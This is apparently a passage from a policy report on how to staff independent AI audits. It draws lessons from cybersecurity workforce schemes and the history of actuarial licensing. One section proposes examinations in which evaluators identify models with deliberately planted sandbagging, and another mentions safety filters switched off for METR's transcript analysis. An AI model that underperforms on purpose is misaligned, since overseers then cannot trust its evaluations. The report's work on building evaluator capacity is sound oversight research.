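Here s is the share of the work that AI can help with, k is the factor by which AI cuts the human time for that part, and c is the extra time spent checking, as a share of the original total. If AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster and checking adds 15%, the result is 0.61, and the 47 people in the example become 29. Even if the AI-assisted part took no human time at all, including checking, the other 40% of the work would still require 19 people. That work would include interviews, decisions about what to test, and arguments with the company over what the results mean.

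Auditors may also use some of the time saved to do more work. Brundage and colleagues want them to monitor AI systems continuously and automate their procedures wherever feasible, because findings can go out of date within days. This would improve audits but might not reduce the number of people needed.

### Too few people, or too little access?

Irwin presents the lack of qualified people as the chief barrier to a strict regime. Nat Purser of AVERI told Irwin that ongoing auditing is "a really intensive ask" but probably not insurmountable. The staffing estimate supports Irwin's view for the Massachusetts bill, which could occupy more than half the staff of the best-known independent evaluators, but not for the Illinois law. Under the illustrative assumptions, nine people could audit six developers, and many of the skills needed already exist in accounting and security firms.

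In METR's investigation, access to transcripts seems to have mattered more than the number of investigators. On its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. METR pointed out the gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI provided a set of 1,196 that covered most of the agents involved. More investigators could not have made up for the missing transcripts. AI tools can also make evaluators more dependent on the company they are evaluating. METR needed OpenAI to raise its usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and to switch off safety filters that were blocking the analysis.

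This kind of dependence can affect what evaluators write. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The FRONTIER Act would help by giving auditors a legal right of access to records, staff and systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that without such a right, safety claims depend on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose.

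Embedding evaluators in the company gives them better access but could make them less independent. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that it was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, made the same point about auditors who have a desk at the company and join the staff for Friday drinks.

Audits also need new methods. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. According to METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, that measure is "close to saturation", meaning that it can barely distinguish between the best models. Twice as many people running the test would learn little more from it. METR expects to be running a replacement over the next 6 to 18 months. Developing new methods takes skilled people,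 often the same ones who would carry out the audits. If evaluations filled all their time, the research that keeps evaluations useful could slow down.

The FRONTIER Act could also limit the supply of verifiers, because it would license only organisations that demonstrate independence from the AI industry. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many existing evaluators share funders and staff with one another and with the AI industry. For example, a METR board member used to be a founding adviser at Transluce, and the head of another evaluation group, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman is hostile to the whole field, and these links don't show that anyone has softened a finding, but a strict regulator might still refuse a licence because of them.

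## Cybersecurity: shortage estimates, scholarships and required certificates

Cybersecurity employers have complained of a staff shortage for well over a decade. Governments have tried many of the remedies that people now propose for AI oversight, including scholarships, approved university courses, standard lists of job roles and compulsory certificates. Industry groups have regularly published estimates of how many workers the field lacks, but these have been poor guides to hiring. The training schemes have better records, which show what they achieved and how long it took.

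### How CyberSeek turns advertisements into a shortage

CyberSeek is a website with figures on cybersecurity jobs and workers in the United States. CompTIA, an industry body that sells certificates, developed it with Lightcast, whose data on job advertisements many of the AI studies also used. It launched in 2016, according to NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's cybersecurity education programme, NICE, is a partner in the project.

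CyberSeek's main figure is its supply/demand ratio. The national ratio on its *Cybersecurity Supply/Demand Heat Map* was 83%, so there were enough workers to fill only 83% of the jobs employers wanted. In June 2023 the ratio was 69%, according to Lightcast's *US Cybersecurity Worker Shortfall Reaches 466,000, CyberSeek™ Data Reveals* (2023). At that time, about 1.1 million people worked in the field, employers had posted 663,434 job advertisements over 12 months, and the country was short of 466,225 workers.

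"Job openings" can't be the right description, because 1.1 million workers for 663,434 openings would be 166 for every 100. The figures fit much better if demand includes the jobs people already hold:

ratio = workers ÷ (workers + unfilled jobs)

Dividing the 1.1 million workers by the sum of those workers and the 466,225 unfilled jobs gives 70%, close to the published 69%. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that employers failed to fill 31 of every 100 jobs they advertised.

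CyberSeek seems to calculate the shortage of workers directly from the number of job advertisements. An earlier release, Lightcast's *New Cyberseek™ Data Show US is Short Nearly 530,000 Cybersecurity Workers*, counted 755,743 advertisements for 2022. In both releases, the shortage equals 70% of the year's advertisements. If CyberSeek takes a fixed share, its estimate will grow whenever employers advertise more, even if they fill every job.

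But the jobs advertised over a year aren't all open at once. The 663,434 jobs would have to stay open for an average of 256 days for 466,225 of them to be vacant on the same day. Across the US economy, official figures for June 2025 are consistent with an average of 43 days. If security jobs took twice that long to fill, about 156,000 would be open at any time, a third of the published shortage.

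Many advertisements are also just to replace workers who have left. If 15% of the 1.1 million workers changed employers each year, their old employers would post 165,000 advertisements a year to replace them, even if nobody left the field. Ghost jobs, which employers advertise but don't intend to fill, would add more. Lightcast itself calls job postings a measure of "recruitment marketing".

The ratio has also changed too fast for training to explain it. It was 72% in Lightcast's *New Cyberseek data demystifies cybersecurity careers*, which used advertisements up to August 2023. The 83% on the heat map was based on advertisements up to the following January. If both figures were right, the shortage would have roughly halved in five months, which is less time than most people need to learn the work. CyberSeek (2025) reported that the ratio was back down to 74% by June 2025. Employers can change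 how much they advertise within months, and a change in CyberSeek's method could also shift the ratio that quickly.

### ISC2's gap of 4.8 million

The best-known worldwide estimate of the shortage came from ISC2, a membership organisation that sells the CISSP, a widely held security certificate. ISC2 surveyed security professionals about staffing in their organisations and scaled up the answers. In 2024 it estimated that 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity and that organisations needed another 4.8 million to be fully secure, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber workforce must almost double to meet global talent need*.

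This estimates how many staff managers think they need, not how many jobs are open. Suppose a hospital has four security staff and their manager thinks it should have seven. The method counts three missing people, even if the hospital has no money for them and has never advertised the posts. In that case, the manager may well be right about the risk, but the hospital would still turn away three graduates who applied.

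The gap grew by 19% in 2024. In the same year, 37% of the professionals ISC2 surveyed reported budget cuts and 25% reported layoffs. Employers who are laying people off may need more security than ever, but they won't hire the missing 4.8 million workers. ISC2 (2025) surveyed 16,029 professionals the following year and found that each figure had fallen by just one percentage point. It didn't publish a new estimate of the gap and concentrated on missing skills instead.

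In *Information Security Matters*, a column for the professional body ISACA, Ross (2025) lists four published estimates of the worldwide shortage of cybersecurity workers, from 2.8 million to 4.8 million. The difference between the highest and the lowest is nearly twice the size of the US cybersecurity workforce. Ross concludes that no one knows the exact number, but still thinks there are a lot of openings.

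Beginners may find few of those openings within reach. In July 2026 the US Defense Department closed applications for its cyber apprenticeships early because it had received more than 15,000 (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). Officials promised more places within weeks. Many people were clearly willing to train, though applying doesn't prove ability and some may have had little idea what the work involves.

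### RAND's forecast that the shortage would solve itself

*Hackers Wanted* (Libicki, Senty and Pollak, 2014) described, roughly, a shortage of experienced people alongside a queue of beginners. The three researchers, from the US research institute RAND, interviewed representatives of 13 government bodies, educational institutions and companies, plus one outside expert. Employers had the most difficulty finding the top 1–5% of the workforce, such as people who can detect a skilled intruder already inside a network or discover an unknown flaw in software. These people could often earn more than $200,000–$250,000 a year. Most were in their 30s or older, because they needed management or marketing skills as well as technical talent.

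The forecast rested on ordinary labour economics. Demand had jumped after 2007, when Russian hackers attacked Estonia and the public learned of Chinese intrusions into the Defense Department. Training takes years, so at first employers could only bid up pay for the people who already had the skills. Government agencies, which can't easily raise salaries, had long vacancies instead. Higher pay would then attract students, and once they graduated, pay would rise more slowly but stay above its 2007 level.

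Libicki and colleagues concluded that the difficulty was "likely to solve itself" and advised against major new programmes. They thought any drastic step would take five to ten years to produce results, by which time demand might have fallen. As a warning, they described an imaginary American born in 1945 who takes up science after the launch of Sputnik, earns a master's degree in engineering around 1969, and enters the aerospace industry just before the layoffs of the early 1970s. They also suggested reducing the need for specialists, for instance by using devices that are harder to infect with malicious software. But they admitted their advice might prove wrong if demand kept rising.

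Demand kept rising, at least until 2022. The RAND study quotes Jeff Moss, a hacking expert who advised the Department of Homeland Security, as expecting shortages of 20,000 to 40,000 people for years to come. CyberSeek's figure for 2023 was more than ten times as high. The methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but the 2022 job advertisements gave no sign that the problem had solved itself.

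RAND's forecast looks more accurate for beginners than for the top few per cent. Supply grew, and ten years after the study, employers were cutting budgets while apprentices waited for places. At the top, METR offered at least $402,048 for a computer forensics specialist, well above RAND's range even after inflation, but one advertisement from an unusual employer is weak evidence. Pay is still the right measure for checking RAND's forecast, which was about pay. CyberSeek's ratio and ISC2's gap don't take it into account.

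### Scholarships in return for government service

In 2000 the US government set up CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service, which pays tuition and a stipend for up to three years of a cybersecurity degree. Graduates must then work in an approved cybersecurity job, usually in government, for as long as they held the scholarship. If they don't start one within 18 months, the scholarship normally becomes a loan.

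The programme grew slowly, from 31 students enrolled in 2001 to 195 in 2011 and 477 in 2024, according to the *2025 SFS Biennial Report* (2026) from the National Science Foundation, which runs it. By October 2025 it had enrolled 6,146 in total, equal to about half a per cent of the US cybersecurity workforce. The scholarships had cost about $621 million for 4,707 recipients by 2022, or $132,000 each, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022), an audit by Congress's watchdog.

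More than 80% of the graduates who started their first approved job between 2015 and October 2025 did so within six months of graduating. The National Security Agency employed 846 graduates. In the latest evaluation, 72% of supervisors said the scheme's graduates were better employees than others in similar jobs. About 14% of graduates who had recently completed their service said their employer had sent them for remedial training.

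Those ratings are encouraging, but they can't show how much the degree contributed. Students need recommendations from professors to win a scholarship, so many would probably have done well anyway. A better test would compare recipients with applicants who narrowly missed out.

NSF reports that the scheme has placed 95.3% of its graduates. That figure leaves out 410 graduates who were still looking for a job and had not reached the 18-month limit. Including them lowers the rate to 88%. It is reasonable not to count them as failures yet, but 410 is a lot for a programme that enrols fewer than 500 people a year. The 88% is also approximate, because the yearly rows in NSF's table add up to 4,056 placements and 210 people still looking, while the bottom row gives 4,724 and 410.

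NSF has even less reliable data on how long graduates stay. GAO found that the programme fully met 13 of 19 legal requirements and partly met the other six, including one to report how long recipients remained in their first jobs. The programme tracked this with surveys that only 32–50% of recipients answered. People who have left government may be less likely to reply, which would make retention look better than it is. More than three years later, NSF was still using surveys, although it had changed its student website to collect the information.

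The programme's greatest weakness was its dependence on one main employer, the federal government. From February 2025, agencies including NASA withdrew job offers as the Trump administration cut the federal workforce (Route Fifty, *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes*, 2025). Jobs with government contractors didn't count towards the service requirement. One student expected to owe $150,000 on top of more than $100,000 of earlier debt. Another scholar told Route Fifty, "I don't want to ever work for the government again", and about 250 scholars organised to seek legal and political help.

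In November 2025 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) promised to postpone the deadlines for many CyberCorps students at once, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025). NSF had paused enrolment that autumn, so only 64 students joined in 2025. It lifted the pause in January 2026.

CSET had asked the academics who run the scheme on campus how to improve it. They wanted shorter waits for security clearances, more places for doctoral and community-college students, and a measure of success other than placing every graduate in the federal government. The last change seems especially sensible after 2025. A graduate who protects a city's water supply would be a success by almost any other measure, but counts as a loss if only federal jobs are included.

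In 2026 NSF added AI to the programme and renamed it CyberAICorps. It now covers the use of AI in cybersecurity and the security of AI systems, so it could become a source of AI evaluators. NSF has already paid for a university course on AI alignment. At its 2024 size, the programme's yearly intake would be more than twice the number of people who now test frontier models outside the AI companies, though most would probably go into ordinary security jobs.

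### University centres and a standard list of jobs

Scholarships are only useful if universities can teach the subject. The National Security Agency and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, set standards for cybersecurity courses and designate institutions that meet them as National Centers of Academic Excellence. This form of accreditation shows that an institution teaches the agreed material, not that a particular graduate can do the work.

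Much of the growth came from training teachers. NSF funded a mentoring project at Whatcom Community College in Washington state, and credits it with a dramatic increase in the number of community colleges that earned the title. A national training centre at the same college now has 543 member institutions and has offered professional development to 2,381 teaching staff. RAND found that universities had little trouble hiring professors, partly because interest in information technology had fallen since the dot-com boom, leaving departments with spare capacity.

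In 2024 NSF and the NSA, the agencies behind the scholarships and the centres, drew up standards for a similar title in AI and cybersecurity. Twelve lead authors from nine institutions finished writing them that September, with help from more than 150 workshop participants. The standards cover two programmes of study, one on securing AI systems and the other on using AI for security. A graduate of the first might know how to stop a thief from copying a model's weights but have no practice in testing whether the model deceives its users.

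The NICE framework is a standard list of cybersecurity roles, with the tasks, knowledge and skills that each requires. The law uses it to define the competence that scholarship holders must have, and federal agencies must label their cybersecurity posts with its codes.

Labelling the posts has been harder than writing the list. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense Recruitment and Retention* (2021) examined how the Defense Department had coded its civilian posts. MeriTalk reported that, of the parts of the department audited, only the Army always followed the rules. The others had no adequate process for checking their codes, and the auditors warned that the department might be unable to direct its recruitment properly.

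CyberSeek also sorts advertisements by NICE category. In June 2025 the largest category was "Oversight and Governance", with 355,590 advertisements, and the smallest was "Investigation", with 19,525. The five categories add up to nearly 1.3 million, far more than the total for any of the years above, so CyberSeek presumably counts many advertisements in more than one category. For example, an advertisement for a job that combines writing security policy and running the firewall could belong in two.

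Libicki and colleagues doubted that finer job categories would do much to match people to jobs, because what people had studied was only loosely related to what they were good at. But a shared list of job categories for AI oversight could have kept researchers from counting environmental compliance jobs as AI governance, and might have helped two people counting OpenAI's safety staff reach similar numbers.

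### The Defense Department's certificate rule

The Defense Department went further than most employers and made certificates compulsory. It announced the policy in Directive 8570 in August 2004 and gave the details in a 2005 manual, *Information Assurance Workforce Improvement Program*. "Information assurance" was then the term for much of cybersecurity. The manual divided staff by type of work and level of responsibility, and listed the commercial certificates that counted for each. For example, CompTIA's Security+ was enough for many mid-level technical jobs, and ISC2's CISSP for more senior ones.

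New staff generally had six months to pass. For existing staff, the department set targets that went from 10% certified by the end of 2007 to 100% by the end of 2010. The organisations behind two of the most quoted shortage estimates both sell certificates that the rule required many people to obtain. Their estimates could still be honest, but neither organisation has a financial reason to find that the field has enough people.

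The compliance rate for such a rule is the number of certified people in the covered posts divided by the total number of people in those posts. The inspector general's findings cast doubt on the second number. If a manager gives a security post the wrong code, an uncertified person in it may be left out of the figures, which would make the compliance rate too high.

A high rate wouldn't show that anyone had become more skilled, either. Some staff would have learned a lot preparing for the examination, but others would have already known the material or soon forgotten it. Because the deadlines were staged, the department could have compared how quickly units that certified their staff early and similar units that did so later found intruders or fixed known flaws. It doesn't seem to have published any such comparison.

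The department eventually stopped relying on certificates alone. Directive 8140 replaced 8570 in August 2015, but the 2005 manual, with amendments, stayed in force until February 2023. Under its replacement, staff can qualify through education, training or a certificate, and must then show on the job that they can do the work. Cybersecurity staff had until February 2025 to meet the education, training or certificate requirement, and staff in other cyber roles had until February 2026. The on-the-job test is more relevant than a general examination, though its value depends on whether the supervisor is competent and willing to fail someone.

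### When certificates help and when they do harm

While the older rule was in force, a US National Academies committee considered whether governments should turn cybersecurity into a formal profession. *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (National Research Council, 2013) treats the field as too varied for a single answer. The committee recommended formal requirements for an occupation only if the work is well defined and stable, the workers have known deficiencies that the requirements could correct, and the benefits outweigh the costs.

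Certificates can be very useful when employers can't judge skill themselves. A small company that needs one security specialist may have nobody able to interview the candidates, but a certificate at least guarantees some basic knowledge. Certificates also show students what to learn and give clients a reason to trust a specialist they don't know.

The main danger is that the requirements fall behind the work. Experts need time to agree on a syllabus, write questions and train teachers, and attackers change their methods in the meantime. Staff may then spend months learning to deal with old threats. The Defense Department kept its manual for 17 years, although the certificate providers updated their examinations during that period. Requirements can also exclude capable people, especially those who taught themselves, and they add time and expense for newcomers just when a field is short of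 staff.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many candidates there are. Suppose 15,000 people apply for apprenticeships and 1,500 of them would do the job well. If 80% of the good candidates and 20% of the others pass an examination, 3,900 people remain, 1,200 of them good. The share of good candidates rises from 10% to 31%, and the employer has 11,100 fewer people to interview. The examination also rejects 300 good candidates, but that hardly matters if there are only 1,000 places.

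If a field with only 200 capable people made all of them take the same examination, it would lose 40. That is about as many as the 39 evaluators who were enough to do all the evaluations for six developers in the staffing estimate for rules like those in the Massachusetts bill. An AI evaluation organization that already gives applicants work tests and a trial period would gain little from the certificate in return.

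The committee's conditions suggest that a minimum standard would suit some oversight jobs better than others. Compliance auditors' methods change slowly, so a standard for them could be useful soon. Frontier evaluation is neither well defined nor stable. METR's best-known test can now barely distinguish between the top models, and a syllabus built around it in 2025 would already need rewriting.

### Practical examinations for penetration testers

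A certificate doesn't have to depend on a written exam. Penetration testers break into clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. A multiple-choice exam can show that a candidate knows how an attack works, but not that they would notice a chance to use it in an unfamiliar network.

CREST, a non-profit body that began in Britain, uses both kinds of examination. Its entry-level paper is multiple choice, while candidates for its higher certificates have to attack test systems within a time limit. CREST also accredits the companies that employ testers. The British government runs a scheme called CHECK for tests of its own systems and other critical ones. The National Cyber Security Centre approves companies to do this work. A specially qualified team leader has to be in charge, but less experienced testers can learn under supervision.

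Practical examinations work well in penetration testing because the examiners put the weaknesses into the test system themselves and can mark candidates against known answers. They can also build new systems as attacks change, but this takes skilled people away from other work, and past candidates may pass on the solutions. A few hours in a test network also reveal little about whether someone can plan a three-week job or explain the results to a hostile client.

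AI examiners could borrow the idea. Researchers can already plant sandbagging in a model, as they did for most of the cases that Hall and Thompson used. A candidate could receive several models, some with planted sandbagging, and have to identify those models and say how confident they are in their answers. Including some harmless models would be important, because an evaluator who accuses every model is not useful.

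Such an examination would test whether candidates can apply known methods carefully, but not whether they would recognise a kind of deception that nobody has thought to plant. To judge that, an employer would have to rely on a candidate's past research or a long period of supervised work.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

The cybersecurity workforce grew partly by retraining people who already worked with computers. RAND found that large organisations chose staff for traits such as curiosity and persistence, then trained them for several months to a few years. Big defence contractors had an advantage because most of their employees had technical backgrounds. AI evaluation also has a large pool of technical workers to draw on. CSET estimated that 519,000 Americans work in AI development, and even half that number would be more than a thousand times the number of outside frontier evaluators.

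But evaluation organisations are poorly placed to do the converting. RAND also found that small organisations hesitate to train people because larger employers may then hire them away. METR and Apollo Research are small, and the frontier labs that compete for their trainees can pay much more. Governments and the labs are best able to train large numbers of evaluators, but lab staff may have conflicts of interest as auditors. A public subsidy for each trainee would help the small organisations with the cost, but it wouldn't give their senior staff more time to supervise.

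A security specialist can also choose among thousands of employers, including banks, hospitals and shops, so the training keeps its value if one stops hiring. Someone who specialises in testing frontier models for dangerous abilities has perhaps a few dozen possible employers, and much of the future demand depends on laws that may not pass. RAND's warning about the aerospace engineer therefore applies more to AI evaluation than it did to cybersecurity. Broad training in machine learning, experiments and security would lower the risk, because graduates could use it in other jobs.

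Compliance auditors are closer to the cybersecurity case. Their firms have staff to supervise newcomers and other clients for the newcomers to work for between AI audits. Auditors still need enough technical knowledge to recognise when a developer's evidence doesn't support its claims, but an employer can teach this to people who already have a career in auditing instead of training someone from scratch.

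In either case, scholarships would be too slow for the first audits. Someone who began a two-year master's degree in autumn 2027 would graduate in 2029, a year after the Illinois audits start, and would then need supervision. Scholarships could still help with the audits of the 2030s. The experience of 2025 suggests that service at state agencies, universities and independent evaluators should count the same as federal service, so that one hiring freeze can't leave a whole year's graduates in debt.

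## Actuaries: examinations, legal duties and slow growth

Actuaries sign opinions that an insurer or pension plan has enough money to pay what it has promised, some of it decades from now. Their judgements resemble an AI auditor's more closely than most security work does. The United States set up a new federal licence for pension actuaries in little more than a year, which looks like about the speed AI oversight now needs. But most of the people who received the licence seem to have been doing the work already.

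### What an actuary certifies

An actuary estimates what future payments are worth today. For each possible payment:

value today = probability of payment × amount ÷ (1 + i)^t

Here t is the number of years until the payment and i is the yearly return on the money. A life insurer adds up the value of its future claims, subtracts the value of the premiums still to come, and holds the difference as a reserve. Actuaries use similar arithmetic to set premiums and to work out how much an employer should pay into a pension plan.

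The amount a plan needs today depends heavily on assumptions. Suppose a plan will certainly owe $1 million in 30 years. If its investments earn 6% a year, it needs $174,000 today, but if they earn 4%, it needs $308,000. An actuary who certifies that $200,000 is adequate is assuming a return of at least 5.5% a year, and nobody will know for decades whether that assumption was right.

An auditor who judges that a developer's safeguards are good enough is in a similar position. The loss is rare and in the future, the evidence comes partly from models, and a bad opinion can look fine for years.

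### Examinations came before licences

Actuaries examined one another for decades before American law gave them reserved roles, tasks that only people with a given qualification may perform. At the Institute of Actuaries, founded in London in 1848, the council elected three fellows a year as examiners. The institute's founding rules, preserved in Masonic Periodicals, listed four subjects: mathematical theory, vital statistics, the construction of tables, and bookkeeping and office routine.

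American actuaries founded their first society in 1889 and introduced examinations in 1896, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Charting the Course*. By the 1960s they had four societies for different kinds of work, but no single qualification that a regulator could write into a rule. The societies created the Academy in 1965 to provide one. They wanted a federal charter for it, but the bill stalled in Congress, so they incorporated it in Illinois.

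The Academy grew by nearly half in its first year without training anyone. It automatically enrolled the fellows of the four societies unless they declined, and let other actuaries apply based on their experience. The American Academy of Actuaries' *1980 Year Book* (1979) gives the number of charter members as 1,427, while the later history gives 1,466. Membership had reached 2,136 by October 1966.

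Judging the experience of people who had never passed an examination was a lot of work and occupied several admissions committees in succession. By 1973 they had admitted only about 400 people that way, out of 3,270 members.

Legal recognition came just as gradually. Indiana passed a law in 1968 under which a state board certified actuaries, but state certification was awkward for actuaries who worked in several states. The Academy then turned to insurance commissioners, who could recognise its members by regulation. By 1973, fourteen states accepted Academy membership as a qualification for signing the annual statements of life and health insurers.

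### The pension law of 1974

The carmaker Studebaker closed its plant in South Bend, Indiana, in December 1963 and ended its underfunded pension plan. Many workers received much smaller pensions than they had expected, or none, according to ASPPA, a pension professionals' society. Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) partly to prevent such losses. The act became law in September 1974 and set minimum standards for funding private pensions. A Society of Actuaries review that November explained that an "enrolled actuary" would have to certify any report to the Labor or Treasury departments that involved actuarial values.

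The two departments had to establish a Joint Board to decide who could enrol. They did so on 31 October 1974, though the Board wasn't fully constituted until the following February (Joint Board for the Enrollment of Actuaries, 2016). The Board asked for comments in March 1975, then proposed rules and held a hearing in June. After widespread criticism, it withdrew much of the draft in August. A second draft served as temporary rules. The Board held its first examination on 31 October 1975, almost 14 months after ERISA became law.

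Congress had set easier minimum terms for people who applied before 1 January 1976. Admitting existing practitioners on easier terms than later entrants is called grandfathering. *Eligibility for enrollment of individuals applying for enrollment before January 1, 1976*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the Board's version of these terms, and a companion rule there covers later applicants.

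| | Applied before 1976 | Applied from 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Three years of responsible pension work, or five years of actuarial work including 18 months on pensions | The same |
| Period in which it counted | Previous 15 years | Previous 10 years |
| Knowledge | One of: the Board's examination; membership of a recognised society, gained by a supervised examination; a suitable degree | Basic actuarial knowledge and pension knowledge, each shown separately |

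A degree in actuarial science was suitable on its own. Graduates in mathematics, statistics or computer science also needed courses in life contingencies, the mathematics of payments that depend on how long people live.

The Board adopted the final rules on 14 January 1976, two weeks after the deadline for applying under the easier terms. Congress had allowed for some delay by letting the Board enrol actuaries temporarily under interim standards, but only until 1 January, according to the text on FindLaw. Applicants therefore had to rely on temporary rules that the Board could still change.

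### Who passed the first examinations

On the first examination, 32% of candidates passed. The rate was 27% in February 1976 and 40% in April, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Tabor v. Joint Board for the Enrollment of Actuaries* (1977), a federal appeals court ruling on the Board's rules.

Some large consulting firms did far better, according to a panel of pension actuaries that spring (Musher, Clausen and colleagues, *ERISA Update*, 1976). Douglas Borton said that 30 people at his firm had taken the examination, some more than once, and all had eventually passed. The Board still turned down several of them for lack of experience. At the Cleveland office of another firm, the Wyatt Company, all nine associates who took the examination passed. The office had fewer than 40 employees, and 19 of them were by then enrolled actuaries.

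Firms with worse results may have been less willing to report them. But the contrast suggests that candidates were more likely to pass if they already did pension calculations every day and had experienced colleagues to help them prepare. Many of these candidates would have been doing much the same work a year earlier, but someone else would have signed it.

Not all of their employers welcomed the change. Robert Smith said his firm had tentatively decided that enrolled actuaries could sign valuation reports only if they were also Academy members or associates of the Society of Actuaries. Borton's firm took a similar position. Both worried about standards, and Smith feared that young staff would see no point in the long process of qualifying as fellows. The firms also had money at stake. James Lastinger, another actuary at the meeting, said that an enrolled actuary had offered to do his firm's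 work for a client at a much lower price.

Those fears show that a law and a profession can define competence very differently. ERISA required actuaries to know enough to certify a pension plan, while fellowship covered much more. A client who needed only the certificate had little reason to pay for a fellow's broader training unless a fellow would have caught something the enrolled actuary missed, and the panel offered no evidence on whether one would.

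### Experienced actuaries go to court

The new rules shut out some people who had done the work for years. A group of them sued in October 1975, arguing that Congress had meant experience alone to be enough. The court estimated that 500 to 1,500 people were in their position.

In July 1977 the judges rejected that argument. Under ERISA, the standards for early applicants "shall include" experience, so the Board could set other requirements too. The plaintiffs also wanted an easier qualification for people who worked only on small plans. A House committee had favoured this because so few people had advanced actuarial skills. The judges agreed that ERISA permitted two tiers but didn't require them.

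The plaintiffs nevertheless won on procedure. The Board had explained its rules only in a court filing, so the judges vacated the rules and told the Board to start again. By then, two plaintiffs in a separate case had passed the April 1976 examination and dropped their suit, according to Musher and colleagues.

AI regulators could face the same problem. The FRONTIER Act would leave verifiers' qualifications to later regulations, and a regulator in a hurry might be tempted to write the rules first and explain them afterwards. Two tiers would also suit AI audits better than they suited pensions, because compliance audits and evaluations already require different people.

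### How many enrolled actuaries were new?

In November 1979, five years after the law passed, 2,429 of the Academy's 5,500 members were enrolled actuaries. The national total was higher, because actuaries could enrol without joining the Academy. The field of AI evaluation is too small today to produce nearly that many licensed specialists within five years of a law passing.

Academy records also show that 820 members of the American Academy of Actuaries belonged to none of the four older societies. Even if all 820 were enrolled, at least 1,609 of the Academy's enrolled members, or 66%, belonged to an older society. Some may have joined one after 1974, but many of the 820 had probably also worked on pensions for years, because the Board required everyone to have experience. People who enrolled without joining the Academy were less likely to belong to an older society, so the national share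 could have been lower.

The Academy's growth is a poor measure of training. Its membership rose by 30% between July 1977 and November 1979, but in January 1979 it had cut its experience requirement to three years. It later accepted enrolment under ERISA as sufficient education. It admitted 801 people in the nine months from February. Over the whole period, membership grew by 32% in consulting and 31% at insurers, so pension work doesn't stand out as the cause. The number of members in government fell from 120 to 116.

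ERISA therefore quickly created a register of people allowed to sign. It also qualified some junior staff years before they would have reached fellowship, which probably raised the number of people who could take responsibility for a plan. It can't have created many pension actuaries from scratch by 1976, since every successful applicant needed at least three years of actuarial experience, including at least 18 months of responsible pension work.

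Employers weren't sure they should train many more pension actuaries. In April 1978 A. Guy Shannon, writing beside The Actuary's *Editorial* (1978), described "three or four years of extra effort" to understand the law and revise plans. Training was slow and expensive, and Shannon wondered whether someone who spent five or ten years on it would end up as one of too many 35-year-old pension actuaries. He guessed, though, that the workload would settle well above its old level.

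He was probably right about the next few years. Over a longer period, the number of federally insured single-employer pension plans fell from about 112,000 in 1985 to fewer than 30,000, which made a licence for pension work less valuable.

### The appointed actuary

The law gradually made one named actuary responsible for an opinion on each insurance company. From 1975, an actuary who signed a US life insurer's annual statement had to say whether its reserves were adequate. According to the Society of Actuaries' *Report of the Historian* (1977), most of the controversy was about the wording, which required the actuary to certify "good and sufficient provision" for everything the company had guaranteed to its policyholders. A similar duty applied to property and liability insurers from 1979.

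In the 1970s, Britain required life insurers to appoint an actuary. American regulators revised their model law in 1990 to require life insurers' boards to appoint one too. The appointed actuary has to consider whether the assets backing the reserves would be enough under different conditions, such as a sharp change in interest rates.

Appointed actuaries are often employees of the company whose reserves they judge, so the law gives them some protection. British legislation from 2000 gave an insurer's actuary the right to see the insurer's books and demand information from its officers, and protected actuaries who reported concerns to the regulator in good faith. In the United States, a property insurer that replaces its appointed actuary must tell the regulator whether the two had significant disagreements in the previous two years, and the departing actuary can respond.

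That last rule would be useful for AI. Evaluators have admitted softening what they disclose because they want developers to invite them back. If a developer had to report why it dropped an evaluator, and the evaluator could respond, the developer would find it harder to hide that a bad result was the reason.

Even a right of access doesn't guarantee good information. Smith told the 1976 panel that many pension plans run jointly by unions and employers couldn't give actuaries complete, accurate records. Yet ERISA required the actuary to certify that the report was complete and accurate. Smith thought that an actuary who relied on unaudited records should say so in the certificate. Similarly, an AI auditor who sees only transcripts selected by the developer should disclose that in the audit report.

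Actuaries also disagreed about independence. A committee of the actuarial societies concluded that an actuary and an accountant with ties to each other shouldn't review each other's work. Samuel Lyons, an actuary at an accounting firm, disagreed and said the accountants had never pressured him. He may have been right about his own firm, but clients couldn't check.

The actuarial profession was slow to develop a system of discipline. It had a code of conduct by 1970 and a disciplinary board from 1973, but its practice standards were a "hodgepodge" until the Academy created a single standards board, in interim form in 1985 and permanently in 1988. A national body to investigate complaints followed in 1991, partly to enforce those standards. By then a series of insurers had failed, and a congressional report had blamed weak state regulation.

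The Joint Board can suspend or end an actuary's enrolment after a hearing. Grounds include misconduct in pension work and, according to the IRS's *Enrolled actuary* page, misconduct over the actuary's own tax return. Continuing education became compulsory only around 1989, when Amoroso (1989) predicted in *A perspective on the CPE requirements for U.S. pension actuaries* that, with some exceptions, the requirement would change little about how actuaries behaved.

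### The path to fellowship today

A candidate for fellowship in the Society of Actuaries must now pass around ten examinations, along with courses and practical assignments. Around half the candidates fail a typical early examination. Most people study while working and commonly need six to ten years to finish. The United States has roughly 30,000 working actuaries, many of whom are associates or still taking examinations.

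Enrolment for pension work is narrower, requiring a few examinations and the same minimum experience as in 1976. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the applicant's supervisor must certify that experience, and if the supervisor isn't an enrolled actuary, an enrolled actuary who knows the work must certify it too. This makes it harder to pass off routine calculation as responsible work, but a new profession then needs qualified people before it can qualify others. The Joint Board avoided this problem in 1975 because the older societies already had thousands of members.

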